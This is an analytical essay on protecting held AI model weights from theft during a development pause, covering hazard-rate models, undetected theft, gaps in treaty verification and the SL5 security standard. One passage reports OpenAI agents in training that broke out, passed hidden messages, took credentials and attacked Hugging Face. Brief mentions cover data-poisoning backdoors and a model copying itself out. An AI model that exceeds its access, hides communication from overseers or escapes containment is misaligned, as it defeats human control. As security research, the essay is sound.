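On this measure, a five-year coordinated pause is about three times as bad as five years of racing, because one theft gives the rival an advantage for the rest of the pause. If the rival steals the model in month 20, it has the advantage for the remaining 40 months.

But racing probably brings a higher hazard, because the developer has to serve customers, keep building new systems and give more people access. At 2% a month, the figures for racing rise to 3.2 months over two years and 9.2 months over five. The two-year pause then looks slightly better than racing, but the five-year pause still looks worse. To make a five-year pause better than racing, the developer has to reduce the hazard during the pause, which is easier if nobody uses the model.

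The table also leaves out how powerful the stolen models are. A model stolen in the fifth year of a race would have five more years of development behind it than one stolen in the fifth year of a coordinated pause, and could be far more dangerous. Someone who worries mainly about the balance between countries may therefore see a long coordinated pause as the riskier choice, while someone who worries about the most dangerous model anyone could steal should prefer it.

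The AI 2027 scenario, which Dean's security forecast supplements, describes repeated theft during a race. China steals the weights of Agent-2, a fictional American model, but not those of its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4. The scenario's writers thought another theft very plausible and considered the choice a toss-up. They had two main reasons for stopping at one:

- After the first theft, the developer and the US government could quickly make the next one harder and slower. In the story, the developer closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so that a similar attempt on the roughly ten-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months.
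- China was only two or three months behind through 2027, so another theft would have gained it little for a much higher cost.

A reader who had commented on the scenario before its release later guessed that China would have stolen at least one more model. This reader had become less confident in limits on outgoing data, because models were getting smaller relative to the training they receive and better compression seemed possible. A thief might also take what a model learned in the later stages of training without copying the whole file. Still, the scenario has only three main models before its developer achieves very good security in December 2027, and events move so fast that a months-long operation can happen only a few times.

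A long coordinated pause weakens two reasons a thief might have to stop after one theft. In a race, a thief who is three months behind and needs three months to copy a model gains nothing, because its own work has caught up by the time the copy is complete. In a five-year coordinated pause, a thief who began copying on the first day would still have 57 months to use the model. The gap also stops closing during the pause, so the thief can't get an equally good model by waiting. A limit on outgoing data that slows copying enough to make theft pointless in a race may therefore only delay theft in a pause.

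If only one company pauses, its weights become less attractive to steal over time, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Once a competitor has a better model, spies have good reason to target that competitor instead. The pausing company becomes safer, but the country as a whole may be no harder to steal from.

### How much China wants the weights

All these calculations assume that a capable rival wants the model. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, gives reasons to doubt that China wants it as badly as Americans tend to assume. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for most purposes.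 China blocks American AI services, and Lohn cites a statement by the US commerce secretary that China had not bought any of the American chips that looser export rules made available.

China's government may also distrust a foreign model. Lohn mentions research in which as few as 250 documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and says that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. A thief could not easily rule out such a trigger by inspecting stolen weights. The risk would matter a great deal if the model ran a power grid, but probably less if it searched for flaws in other people's software on an isolated computer.

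Lohn concludes that China's incentives to steal American AI are "mixed" and growing. The best models now give their owners an advantage in hacking. Outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos, so if China wanted to know what it could do, Lohn said, "they have to steal it". Anthropic also had a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes it a more attractive target. The list of flaws loses value as people fix them, but intruders who came for it might also find a way to the weights.

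Holding back a model's weights gives an intelligence agency a reason to steal them, which a public release would remove. China's commercial strategy gives its companies less reason to steal, because a company that gave away or sold a stolen model would risk revealing where it came from. The company could still use the stolen model privately to train its own models, much as it now uses public ones.

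The distillation campaigns suggest that Chinese companies want frontier abilities, at least when they can get them cheaply. They are weaker evidence that the companies or the government would accept the cost and political risk of stealing weights. But the cheaper methods have become harder since Lohn testified. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American companies and the US government acting against tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on.

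If low demand halved the hazard to 0.5% a month, the expected loss with a nine-month gap would fall to 0.2 months in a unilateral pause and 2.3 months in a five-year coordinated one. The coordinated pause would still have a much higher loss. Its risk also depends on what the Chinese government will want several years from now, and testimony from 2026 is a poor guide to that. Other states and criminal groups may want the model even if China does not.

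## Theft that nobody notices

A developer may never learn that its model's weights were stolen, whoever took them, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original on its server, working as before. The owner of a stolen object can see that it is missing, and even in the Minot case, the Air Force noticed its mistake after about a day and a half. Any evidence of a copied model is indirect, such as an entry in an access log, unusual outgoing traffic or, years later, a rival with abilities that nobody can explain.

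A careful thief can avoid leaving most of this evidence. An intelligence agency can run the model on isolated computers to look for software flaws or help its own researchers, without needing to sell access or publish the model's output. Even if a company built a product on stolen weights, the product's resemblance to the original model would prove little, because a model distilled from the original would also resemble it.

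### What a developer can infer from silence

Suppose the chance of theft by month 24 is 20% and the developer detects half of all thefts. Out of 100 such pauses, 20 end in theft, and the developer detects 10 of them. In the other 90 pauses there is no alarm, but a thief has the weights in 10 of them. After two years without an alarm, the chance that the weights have been stolen is therefore about 11%. If the developer detects only one theft in five, a thief has the weights in 16 of the 96 pauses without an alarm, or about 17%.

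With P for the cumulative theft probability and q for the share of thefts that the developer detects, the chance that the weights are gone despite the silence is

P(1 − q)/(1 − Pq)

The table uses the hazard rate that produces 20% after 24 months, about 0.93% a month.

| Length of hold | Chance of theft | Weights gone despite silence, 90% detected | Half detected | One in five detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
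| 6 weeks | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 6 months | 5.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 24 months | 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 17% |
| 60 months | 43% | 7% | 27% | 37% |
| 120 months | 67% | 17% | 51% | 62% |

A developer that detects half of all thefts and has no alarm in ten years should still think it slightly more likely than not that somebody has the weights. The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring in a long pause. After six weeks it halves the estimated risk, from 1.4% to 0.7%, but after ten years it lowers the risk by only a quarter, from 67% to 51%.

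The table assumes that the developer detects a theft immediately or never. If it eventually detects half of all thefts but takes a year on average, the 11% at month 24 rises to 15%, because the developer has not yet detected some of the thefts that it eventually will. With that delay, having detected no theft by six weeks would be almost no evidence that none has occurred, though the risk is small by then anyway.

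A deliberate search is more useful than waiting. If outside investigators examined the systems at month 24 and could find half of the thefts that the developer had missed, finding none would lower the 11% probability to about 6%, whereas another month without a detected theft would raise it slightly. The share of thefts that a developer detects is hard to estimate because the developer can't count the ones it missed. Staged thefts would give a rough figure, but a test team is probably easier to catch than a foreign agency.

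### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how late a developer can learn what has happened on its own systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) traces the attack back to May 8, when an AI agent in training at OpenAI found that it could write files to a shared software store. Other agents soon began using the store to leave each other messages. By May 26 the agents had indirect access to the internet, which OpenAI had not given them.

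OpenAI had several chances to see what its agents were doing. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that one of the company's teams noticed the messages in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. On July 4 the agents overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages and revoked the credentials the agents had taken, but four days later the agents found another way to communicate.

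Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, 2026). On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realized that its own agents were the attacker, 73 days after the first agent wrote to the store.

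These agents were much less discreet than a spy would be, since they left messages in a shared store and crashed it. They also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. But the attack happened during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, so staff had reason to expect strange behavior.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is not very reassuring for a hold, because researchers use a held model internally, outside the production systems. The main model in the attack is now also a held model. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

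Nobody appears to have confirmed that any weights left OpenAI during the incident. The 7% forecast on Metaculus was only for confirmation before 2027, so the chance that weights left depends on how likely a real copy is to be confirmed by then. If confirmation were nearly certain, the forecast would imply a chance of about 7%. If only one such case in five would be confirmed in time, it would imply 35%.

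### How a coordinated pause could fail silently

An undetected theft could do the most damage in a coordinated pause, where each party's restraint depends on what it believes about the others. The argument has four premises:

1. One party obtains a copy of another's held weights.
2. It can run or improve the model on computers that it has not declared.
3. The other parties do not find out.
4. They keep pausing because they believe that nobody has gained an advantage.

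If all four are true, the agreement appears to be working while one party pulls ahead.

The first premise holds if even one theft succeeds, and that becomes more likely with every year of the pause. Keeping the weights in encrypted storage is the most direct way to prevent a theft. But the United States and China both have strong models already, so either could cheat with its own weights, and stealing the other's would only close a gap of months. A party without a frontier developer would gain far more from a theft.

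The second premise depends on how many chips a party can hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to impose such a halt. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

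Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 3.6-terabyte model discussed earlier. But Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly run models at half or a quarter of their full size. At a quarter, that model would take up 900 gigabytes and fit on 12 chips, which the treaty would not require anyone to declare. A ten-terabyte model at a quarter of its size would need about 32 chips, which is over the limit, but the drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

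Running one copy is enough to look for software flaws, but improving the model takes more computing. The draft caps further training of an older model at 10²³ operations, about 0.5% of what OpenAI used to train the original GPT-4. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach that cap, and to reach 10²⁵ operations, a much more serious effort.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the cap | Time for 10²⁵ operations | When the coalition aims to have registered clusters this size |
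|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 20 years | Year 2 |

The drafters think clusters of 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that those below 100 could become quite difficult to find. A party with 100 hidden chips could make only modest changes to a stolen model during a six-month pause, but would have time for a major training run during a five-year one. The limits on cluster size therefore protect a short pause better than a long one, unless inspectors keep finding smaller clusters.

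The third premise requires everyone involved to keep the secret, including the thieves, the people who run the computers and whoever uses the results. A defector or a spy could reveal the theft at any time, though possibly too late. Fuchs confessed and the FBI identified Hall only after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb.

The fourth premise is less certain than it looks, because the victim still has the model. A thief who only runs the model has caught up with the others. To get ahead, the thief must use it for something the others have given up, such as AI research. The others can also make the premise less likely to hold by assuming from the start that a theft may have happened. For example, they could search for thefts every year and continue their own safety research.

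Suppose that over five years there is a 20% chance that a party steals the weights, a 50% chance that it can then make serious use of them in secret, a 50% chance that nobody finds out, and a 90% chance that the others keep pausing. Multiplying these gives a 4.5% chance of a silent failure. The inputs are invented, and they depend on each other. For example, a party that uses ten times as many hidden chips gains more from the model but is more likely to get caught.

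### Access logs and forensic watermarks

An access log records who opened the weight files and when. It can be very effective for detecting theft during a hold, because people have few legitimate reasons to open the files. If researchers take the model out of storage four times a year, somebody can check every entry by hand. However, an insider who copies the files during an approved session leaves an entry that looks normal, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to change the log. The developer should therefore store the log on a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't alter. It also needs to keep the log for the whole hold, not just the usual 90 days.

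A forensic watermark can help trace a model after it has been stolen. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in a model by slightly changing randomly chosen weights. The message can record the exact time and the data center or server that the copy came from. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read the whole message without errors after training the model on another 1.2 million tokens. They tested one layer of the model and assumed that others would behave similarly. They did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose, and the heavy compression that speeds up a theft might also damage it.

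In a long pause, the date in the watermark would be valuable because it would show whether the thief had used the model for three months or three years, and which server to investigate. But somebody has to obtain the stolen copy to read the watermark, which may happen if a criminal group sells the weights or a leak makes them public. A state that keeps its copy on an isolated computer gives nobody that opportunity, so watermarks do little to raise the share of careful state thefts that the victim detects.

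### Models trained before the agreement

Stolen weights from before a pause are a weakness in current plans for verifying one. MIRI's draft caps further training of older models but does not ban running them. MIRI reasons that nobody can prevent the use of older models, because many have openly released weights, but that preventing large modifications is feasible. None of the draft's 15 articles requires a party to list the unreleased models it holds, guard them to a given standard or report their theft.

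A thief might not need hidden computers to run a stolen model. Parties may run existing models on declared chips, and inspectors mainly check that nobody is using the chips for large-scale training. The draft also limits what inspectors can learn about a party's secrets, so they might not notice that the model belongs to someone else.

The drafters acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues write that once somebody has trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control its use as well as new training. Their framework focuses on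 training, and they expect controls on use to be more invasive. So the draft is better suited to a pause that begins before dangerous models exist than to one meant to hold back a dangerous model that already exists.

Scher and Thiergart's earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), has a similar gap. It concentrates on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and checking that evaluations test the right model. Scher and Thiergart also discuss monitoring how parties use a trained model, which requires knowing about every copy. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitor that data center closely. A single stolen copy defeats this because it can be run elsewhere, and if nobody noticed the theft, inspectors would keep watching only the original data center. They list securing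 weights among the measures that need an early start, and they expect most of the methods they describe to need years of development.

Some of their methods might help with older weights. One uses protected areas on a chip that run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Inspectors could in principle use these areas to check every model on declared computers for registered watermarks. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a state, and the check would miss any model running on undeclared computers.

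For undeclared computers, the draft relies mostly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. It allows parties to use satellites, intercepted signals and "cyber" methods to verify compliance, within international law, and forbids other parties to interfere. This might make theft harder to recognize, because a developer that finds a foreign agency in its network could not easily tell whether the agency came to check for violations or to copy the weights.

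Suspicion can also lead to an inspection. The inspected country must grant access within 24 hours, and the draft allows 20 inspections in a country each year. But the coalition's executive council must approve each one by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would presumably increase suspicion, and each country would run its own verification anyway. Countries outside the agreement are harder to deal with. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would not have to enforce the ban on those countries, only to assist or not impede reasonable measures by others.

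### Reasons to keep a theft secret

A developer that detects a theft still has to decide whom to tell, and OpenAI's experience shows that disclosure can bring legal and political pressure. After it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Sabin. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack in a letter calling on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development. In the letter, which appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, he quotes the companies' earlier promises to stop and threatens action by the Senate. People who favor a pause may welcome this pressure, but it gives companies a reason to hesitate before reporting the next incident.

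OpenAI also had less choice about disclosure than the victim of a weight theft would have, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A weight theft may have no outside victim to announce it. Disclosure does benefit others. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests.

In a coordinated pause, a developer would have more reasons not to disclose a theft. An announcement would show the thief what the developer can detect, and it may push the developer's own government to leave the agreement. The government might also order the developer to keep quiet to protect an intelligence source. If a developer detects half of all thefts and discloses half of those, the other parties learn of one theft in four. After two years without an announcement, they should put the chance that somebody has the weights at 16%, while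 a developer that has had no alarm in that time should put it at 11%.

MIRI's draft would make it easier to share such information by setting up a confidential channel for intelligence and protecting whistleblowers, even those who have signed nondisclosure agreements. But the draft doesn't list theft of older weights as a violation, so an employee who knew of a hidden theft might have to argue that it seriously increased the risk of human extinction.

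False alarms are dangerous too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular country is secretly using stolen weights. Suppose also that suspicious evidence, such as unexplained electricity use or an ambiguous intercepted message, would turn up in 60% of cases if the country is guilty and in 5% if it is innocent. When such evidence appears, there is only a 39% chance that the country is guilty. If the other countries abandoned the pause at that point, they would more often than not be ending an agreement that the accused country had kept.

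An innocent country would struggle to clear itself, because inspectors who can establish that a building contains no data center still can't establish that nobody in the country has a drive with a copy of the weights. The draft requires an accused party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. These deadlines are more realistic for questions about buildings than about files. The draft also allows members to act against suspected superintelligence development, including by military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and the council reviews each action only after it begins.

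Like the risk of theft, the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of the pause. If there were a 2% chance each year of a false alarm serious enough to end the agreement, 18% of ten-year pauses would end that way. More sensitive monitoring would catch more thefts but probably also raise more false alarms. Parties to a long pause would therefore need to agree in advance on a response to suspected theft that doesn't require certainty, such as a joint search of the victim's logs and a period of closer monitoring for everyone.

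## The security level that each length of pause requires

Before a pause begins, the people responsible for it can decide how much total risk of theft they will accept, then use the hazard formula to calculate the highest monthly risk that stays within that limit. A limit that looks easy to meet over six weeks is very demanding over ten years because the monthly risk has to be much lower.

### Working back from a limit on the total risk

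Let P be the highest cumulative theft probability they will accept and T the length of the pause in months. The highest constant hazard rate that stays within the limit is

−ln(1 − P)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. For a limit of 10%, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105. Dividing this by 1.38 months (six weeks) gives 7.6% a month, while dividing it by 24 months gives 0.44%.

| Length of pause | Highest monthly hazard for a 10% limit | Average time to a theft at that hazard | Highest monthly hazard for a 1% limit |
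|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 7.6% | 13 months | 0.73% |
| 6 months | 1.8% | 4.7 years | 0.17% |
| 24 months | 0.44% | 19 years | 0.042% |
| 60 months | 0.18% | 47 years | 0.017% |
| 120 months | 0.09% | 95 years | 0.008% |

A ten-year pause requires a hazard 87 times lower than a six-week pause does. The limit applies to all attackers combined. If five foreign agencies were equally likely to steal the weights during a two-year pause, each could contribute at most 0.09% a month, which is the combined limit for a ten-year pause.

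The record of past thefts gives some evidence about security for the shortest pauses. Fifteen developer-years without a theft put an upper limit of about 1.7% a month on the risk, well below the 7.6% that a six-week pause allows but almost four times what a two-year pause allows. By the same rule of three, it would take about 57 developer-years without a theft to support the 0.44% a month that a two-year pause allows, and about 285 to support the 0.09% that a ten-year pause allows. No company can therefore show from its own history that it is ready to hold a model for ten years, and it would have to rely on the design of its security and on staged attacks.

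The illustrative figures for intruders already inside the network lead to a similar conclusion. The chance that a capable group was inside on the first day of a pause was put at 30%, and the chance that such a group would finish the theft within six weeks at 20%. The combined risk is 6%, which is within the 10% limit. Over two years, the group's chance of success was 68%, so the risk from this source alone would be about 20%, double the limit.

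### Choosing the limit

Deciding whether a 10% risk is acceptable requires judging how bad a theft would be and how much it would cost to make one less likely.

Suppose a theft would do $100 billion of harm, and spending $5 billion on better security would cut its probability from 10% to 1%. This would prevent $9 billion of expected harm, so the security is worth paying for. But if the developer would suffer only a fifth of the harm, it would be spending $5 billion to save itself an expected $1.8 billion, and it might prefer to accept the 10% risk.

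Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. Most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, and a company that invests heavily on its own loses ground to its competitors. A coordinated pause eases the competition, but most of the harm would still fall on others, so a developer that sets its own limit will probably choose one that is too lax for everyone else.

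People who agree about the harm from a theft can still disagree about how much risk of theft to accept. Someone who expects a disastrous race without the pause might accept a risk well above 10%, while someone who thinks the world could do without the model might refuse even 1%, since the developer could delete the weights and prevent any later theft.

The limit also only has to cover the months in which a theft would matter. In a unilateral pause with a nine-month lead, a rival developer has little use for the weights after the ninth month. Keeping the risk over those nine months to 10% requires a hazard of at most 1.2% a month, even if the pause lasts five years. In a five-year coordinated pause, a theft would matter throughout, so the same 10% limit requires a hazard of at most 0.18% a month.

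### Security levels with a time span

RAND's levels describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but not for how long. Dean's version adds a time period by requiring a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If attackers made one such attempt every two months, and each attempt were independent, the probability that the weights would stay safe for two years would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. Dean does not make this calculation, and it depends on the assumption that attempts are repeated and independent.

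In a more favorable reading, from an online discussion of RAND's scale, SL5 means an 80 to 90% chance of withstanding one of China's top-priority cyber operations for two years. Extended in the same way, this gives a 33 to 59% chance of lasting ten years (0.8⁵ to 0.9⁵).

| Length of pause | 95% for two months (Dean) | 80% for two years | 90% for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 97% | 99% | 99% |
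| 24 months | 54% | 80% | 90% |
| 60 months | 21% | 57% | 77% |
| 120 months | 5% | 33% | 59% |

*Chance that nobody steals the weights, if the hazard stays constant.*

Keeping the risk of theft to 10% requires at least a 90% chance of no theft in the row for the planned length. Every column easily meets this requirement at six weeks, but only the last does at two years, and none do for longer pauses. A developer that matched the last column would have to reduce its hazard to a fifth of that level to stay within the limit for ten years. On these readings, SL5 is about right for a two-year pause if it works as well as its supporters hope, but it is not enough for a ten-year one.

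The columns differ mainly because they assume different numbers of attempts. An OC5 operation takes years, so a state is unlikely to launch a new one every two months. With one attempt a year, Dean's 95% would give 0.95², or about 90%, over two years, the same as the most favorable reading. A security level quoted as a probability is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how often attackers will try.

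Dean's two-month cutoff also means that a developer could meet the definition with a defense that would fail early in a two-year pause. Suppose a cap on outgoing data makes a full copy of the weights take 70 days. Nobody can then steal them over the network in under two months, so the developer meets the definition for that kind of theft, but a thief can still finish the copy on day 70.

### Protecting a file in use for two years

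In the same discussion, someone who used to work in high-security settings objected to the 80 to 90% reading. They first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities, comparable to the survival of the government, and thought that nothing short of never creating the target could give 80% protection against that for two years. After learning that the phrase meant RAND's OC5, they still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file for two years while it is in use.

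The skeptic argued that RAND's measures would fail even if a company adopted them all, because they don't cover many standard spying techniques. The skeptic also argued that no company would adopt them all, because strict isolation and a trusted supply chain are too disruptive. In the skeptic's experience, organizations that ask for the highest level of assurance tend to reject what it requires, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. The skeptic thought that security this strict would practically shut a company down and give the lead to a competitor that did without it. The skeptic preferred preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted that companies would do that either, because they would have to admit that their defenses will probably fail.

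There is reason to doubt the optimistic reading as a prediction. RAND's own claim for SL5 is more cautious and gives no percentage or time period. The 80 to 90% figure also applies to an effort by only one country. If three countries each had an independent 10 to 20% chance of success over two years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27 to 49%. Nobody has tested the figure, because, according to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such operations. The percentage is a reasonable target for designers, but there is little evidence that they can reach it.

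Some of the skeptic's premises are weak too. The skeptic gave no examples of the missing techniques, and RAND's list of attacks, which Nevo reprints, includes bribery, extortion, planting job candidates, armed break-ins and military takeover. The bugged typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow are better evidence for the skeptic, because they worked for years inside a guarded building without any computer network. But those bugs had to send out only what somebody typed, which is far less data than the terabytes a thief would have to get out to steal a model.

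The claim that nobody would accept isolation now looks less certain. The 2026 draft of the SL5 standard bans all outside connections, and Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions. Those contributors do not necessarily endorse the draft, and helping to write it is much easier than complying with it. The skeptic's prediction about weaker substitutes has also partly come true, since the draft replaces government clearances with private background checks and lets a company's own security chief approve its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list both as possible weaknesses.

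A pause changes the argument most. Security that would shut a company down is much less of a sacrifice once the company has agreed to stop, and in a coordinated pause no competitor is free to take the lead. The skeptic was also talking about a file in use, and the objection is persuasive for a model that hundreds of people and programs use every day, but much less so for an encrypted copy on drives that nobody plugs in.

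Deletion remains an option if neither kind of protection is good enough. Training a similar model after a ten-year pause would probably cost less than training the original did, if training methods kept improving. However, researchers could not study the model in the meantime, and deletion does nothing about a copy already stolen.

### What the SL5 standard asks for

The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, covers only the requirements that a developer has to plan for years in advance, and leaves most ordinary security measures to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Like a company in a hold, such a company would use its best model mostly in house.

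The draft divides the developer's systems into two layers. The outer layer is a network for research and internal use, with no internet connection. It can include several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the programs that need direct access to them. Each enclave stays within one facility. Staff cannot write code interactively inside an enclave, and must test and digitally sign every program before it runs there.

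Hardware also caps the data that can leave an enclave, so the cap should hold even if nobody notices an intruder. The draft gives no number for the cap. A developer should choose one that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", which requires some idea of how long the pause will last. If a thief could compress the 3.6-terabyte model discussed earlier to a tenth of its size, a cap of 8.6 gigabytes a day would make a full copy take six weeks. Making it take two years would require a cap of about 490 megabytes a day, and ten years would require about 99 megabytes a day.

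Even the ten-year cap would leave room for the 30 megabytes a day that a thousand employees might read, but not for a large group of AI agents that sent all their output outside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a general plan for less capable models to carry out. A developer that extends a short pause would need to tighten the cap at once, because anything a thief has already copied counts toward a complete model.

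The other requirements that take years concern buildings, chips and people:

- The rooms follow the US intelligence agencies' standard for handling highly classified information. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. The draft bans wireless devices inside and normally does not allow windows.
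- AI chips must protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they are attached to. They have to block that computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short, partly because Nvidia's security design does not cover physical attacks.
- Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. The company rechecks people at the top level every 13 months.

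That last rule would mean nine further checks during a ten-year pause, which should help catch employees who become spies years after they were hired. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can ever be thorough enough against a leading state. Companies may need government help or new laws, and either could take years.

Chips are probably the hardest part to speed up, because the manufacturer has to design the security features into them before production begins. Buildings require less invention but still take time to construct.

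A hold could make SL5 easier to reach. The chip requirements protect weights while a computer is using them, so a developer that keeps its model on encrypted drives could skip those requirements. It would also need a much smaller secure building and only a few trusted custodians. The draft does not describe a cheaper version of SL5 for models in storage, but one would be useful for a long pause because it might be ready years before the full version.

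Other problems would remain even after a developer met every requirement. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for content designed to manipulate a model, and the draft calls for more research. The draft also contains no measures specifically against a model that tries to copy itself out, although many of the defenses against spies would help. Thiergart said in the 2025 talk that even strong containment could only delay a superintelligent model's escape. If that is right, a ten-year pause might outlast the containment of a sufficiently capable model, whatever foreign agencies did.

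### How soon SL5 could be ready

The leading American companies appear to be well short of SL5. Recent security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. The reviews used RAND's scale, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below level three.

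Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Faisal reports that in an August risk report, Anthropic said its current safeguards were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them. This is better evidence than an outside assessment based on limited access, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

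In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some perhaps starting on SL4. He also thought that the industry needed SL5 within one to two years and was probably about three years late in starting. The recent reviews suggest that developers have not moved far since then, though the assessors and methods differ.

Estimates of when SL5 could be ready measure different things:

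| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | 2028 or 2029 | Developers start now on the slow requirements |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Up to 6 months to switch on | Those requirements are already in place |
| Dean | About 12 months from level three to level five | A top-priority government effort in 2027, with superhuman AI hackers available |
| Nevo | A program of two to three years | The White House coordinates government agencies |

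The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft standard, wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives this target and warns that, if current trends continue, SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research.

Dean's 12-month timeline looks optimistic outside the scenario. New chips and secure buildings would be hard to finish in a year, although a government could save time by adapting buildings it already has. Dean reports that polls of security professionals at AI security workshops found a consensus that companies would probably need government help to implement SL5. There was weaker agreement that they would need it at the highest level of priority and that the work would take more than six months. The six-month result is compatible with both Dean's one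 year and the task force's two or three, but the polls are some evidence that a company could not reach SL5 on its own during a brief pause.

### A government program to build it early

Nevo, an author of RAND's study of model weights, thinks the United States would be years away from protecting its AI systems even if national security suddenly depended on it. Nevo proposes a sprint to develop the necessary tools before anyone needs them. Companies would not have to use them immediately, which is meant to avoid slowing AI progress.

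The program covers software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared security operations. The defense research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. Other agencies would help chip companies adopt anti-tampering protections that the government has not yet shared. Every three months, government hackers and spies would attack important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use, including breaking into buildings and using real employees' passwords.

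The small prototype data centers that Nevo wants the government to build first may be the most useful part of the proposal during a pause. They would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch, which is roughly what researchers need during a pause. Nevo also suggests using them in emergencies to house models that turn out after training to need exceptional protection. The full-scale centers would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

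IFP, a US think tank that published Nevo's proposal, was still recommending a government prototype at SL4 or SL5 in August 2026. It cites RAND's estimate that a small secure data center for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Even $345 million is less than half a percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its stock market listing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to protecting one held model. A developer would still need to get the center built in time and move the weights there securely.

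### The months before stronger protection arrives

A six-week pause would end before a developer could switch on SL5, even if all the buildings and chips were ready. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would also be too short, unless the final step takes only the task force's three-month minimum. During a brief pause, the weights have only the protection the developer had already prepared. That may be acceptable under a 10% limit, since even a theft risk of 2% a month adds up to less than 3% over six weeks.

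A long pause lasts until better security is available, but the weights need protection from the first day. As an invented example, suppose the hazard of theft is 2% a month for the first 18 months, while the developer prepares for SL5, and 0.2% a month afterwards. The monthly hazards add up to 0.36 over the first 18 months, so the chance of theft by month 18 is about 30%. The next 42 months add only 0.084, which raises the chance of theft by month 60 to about 36%.

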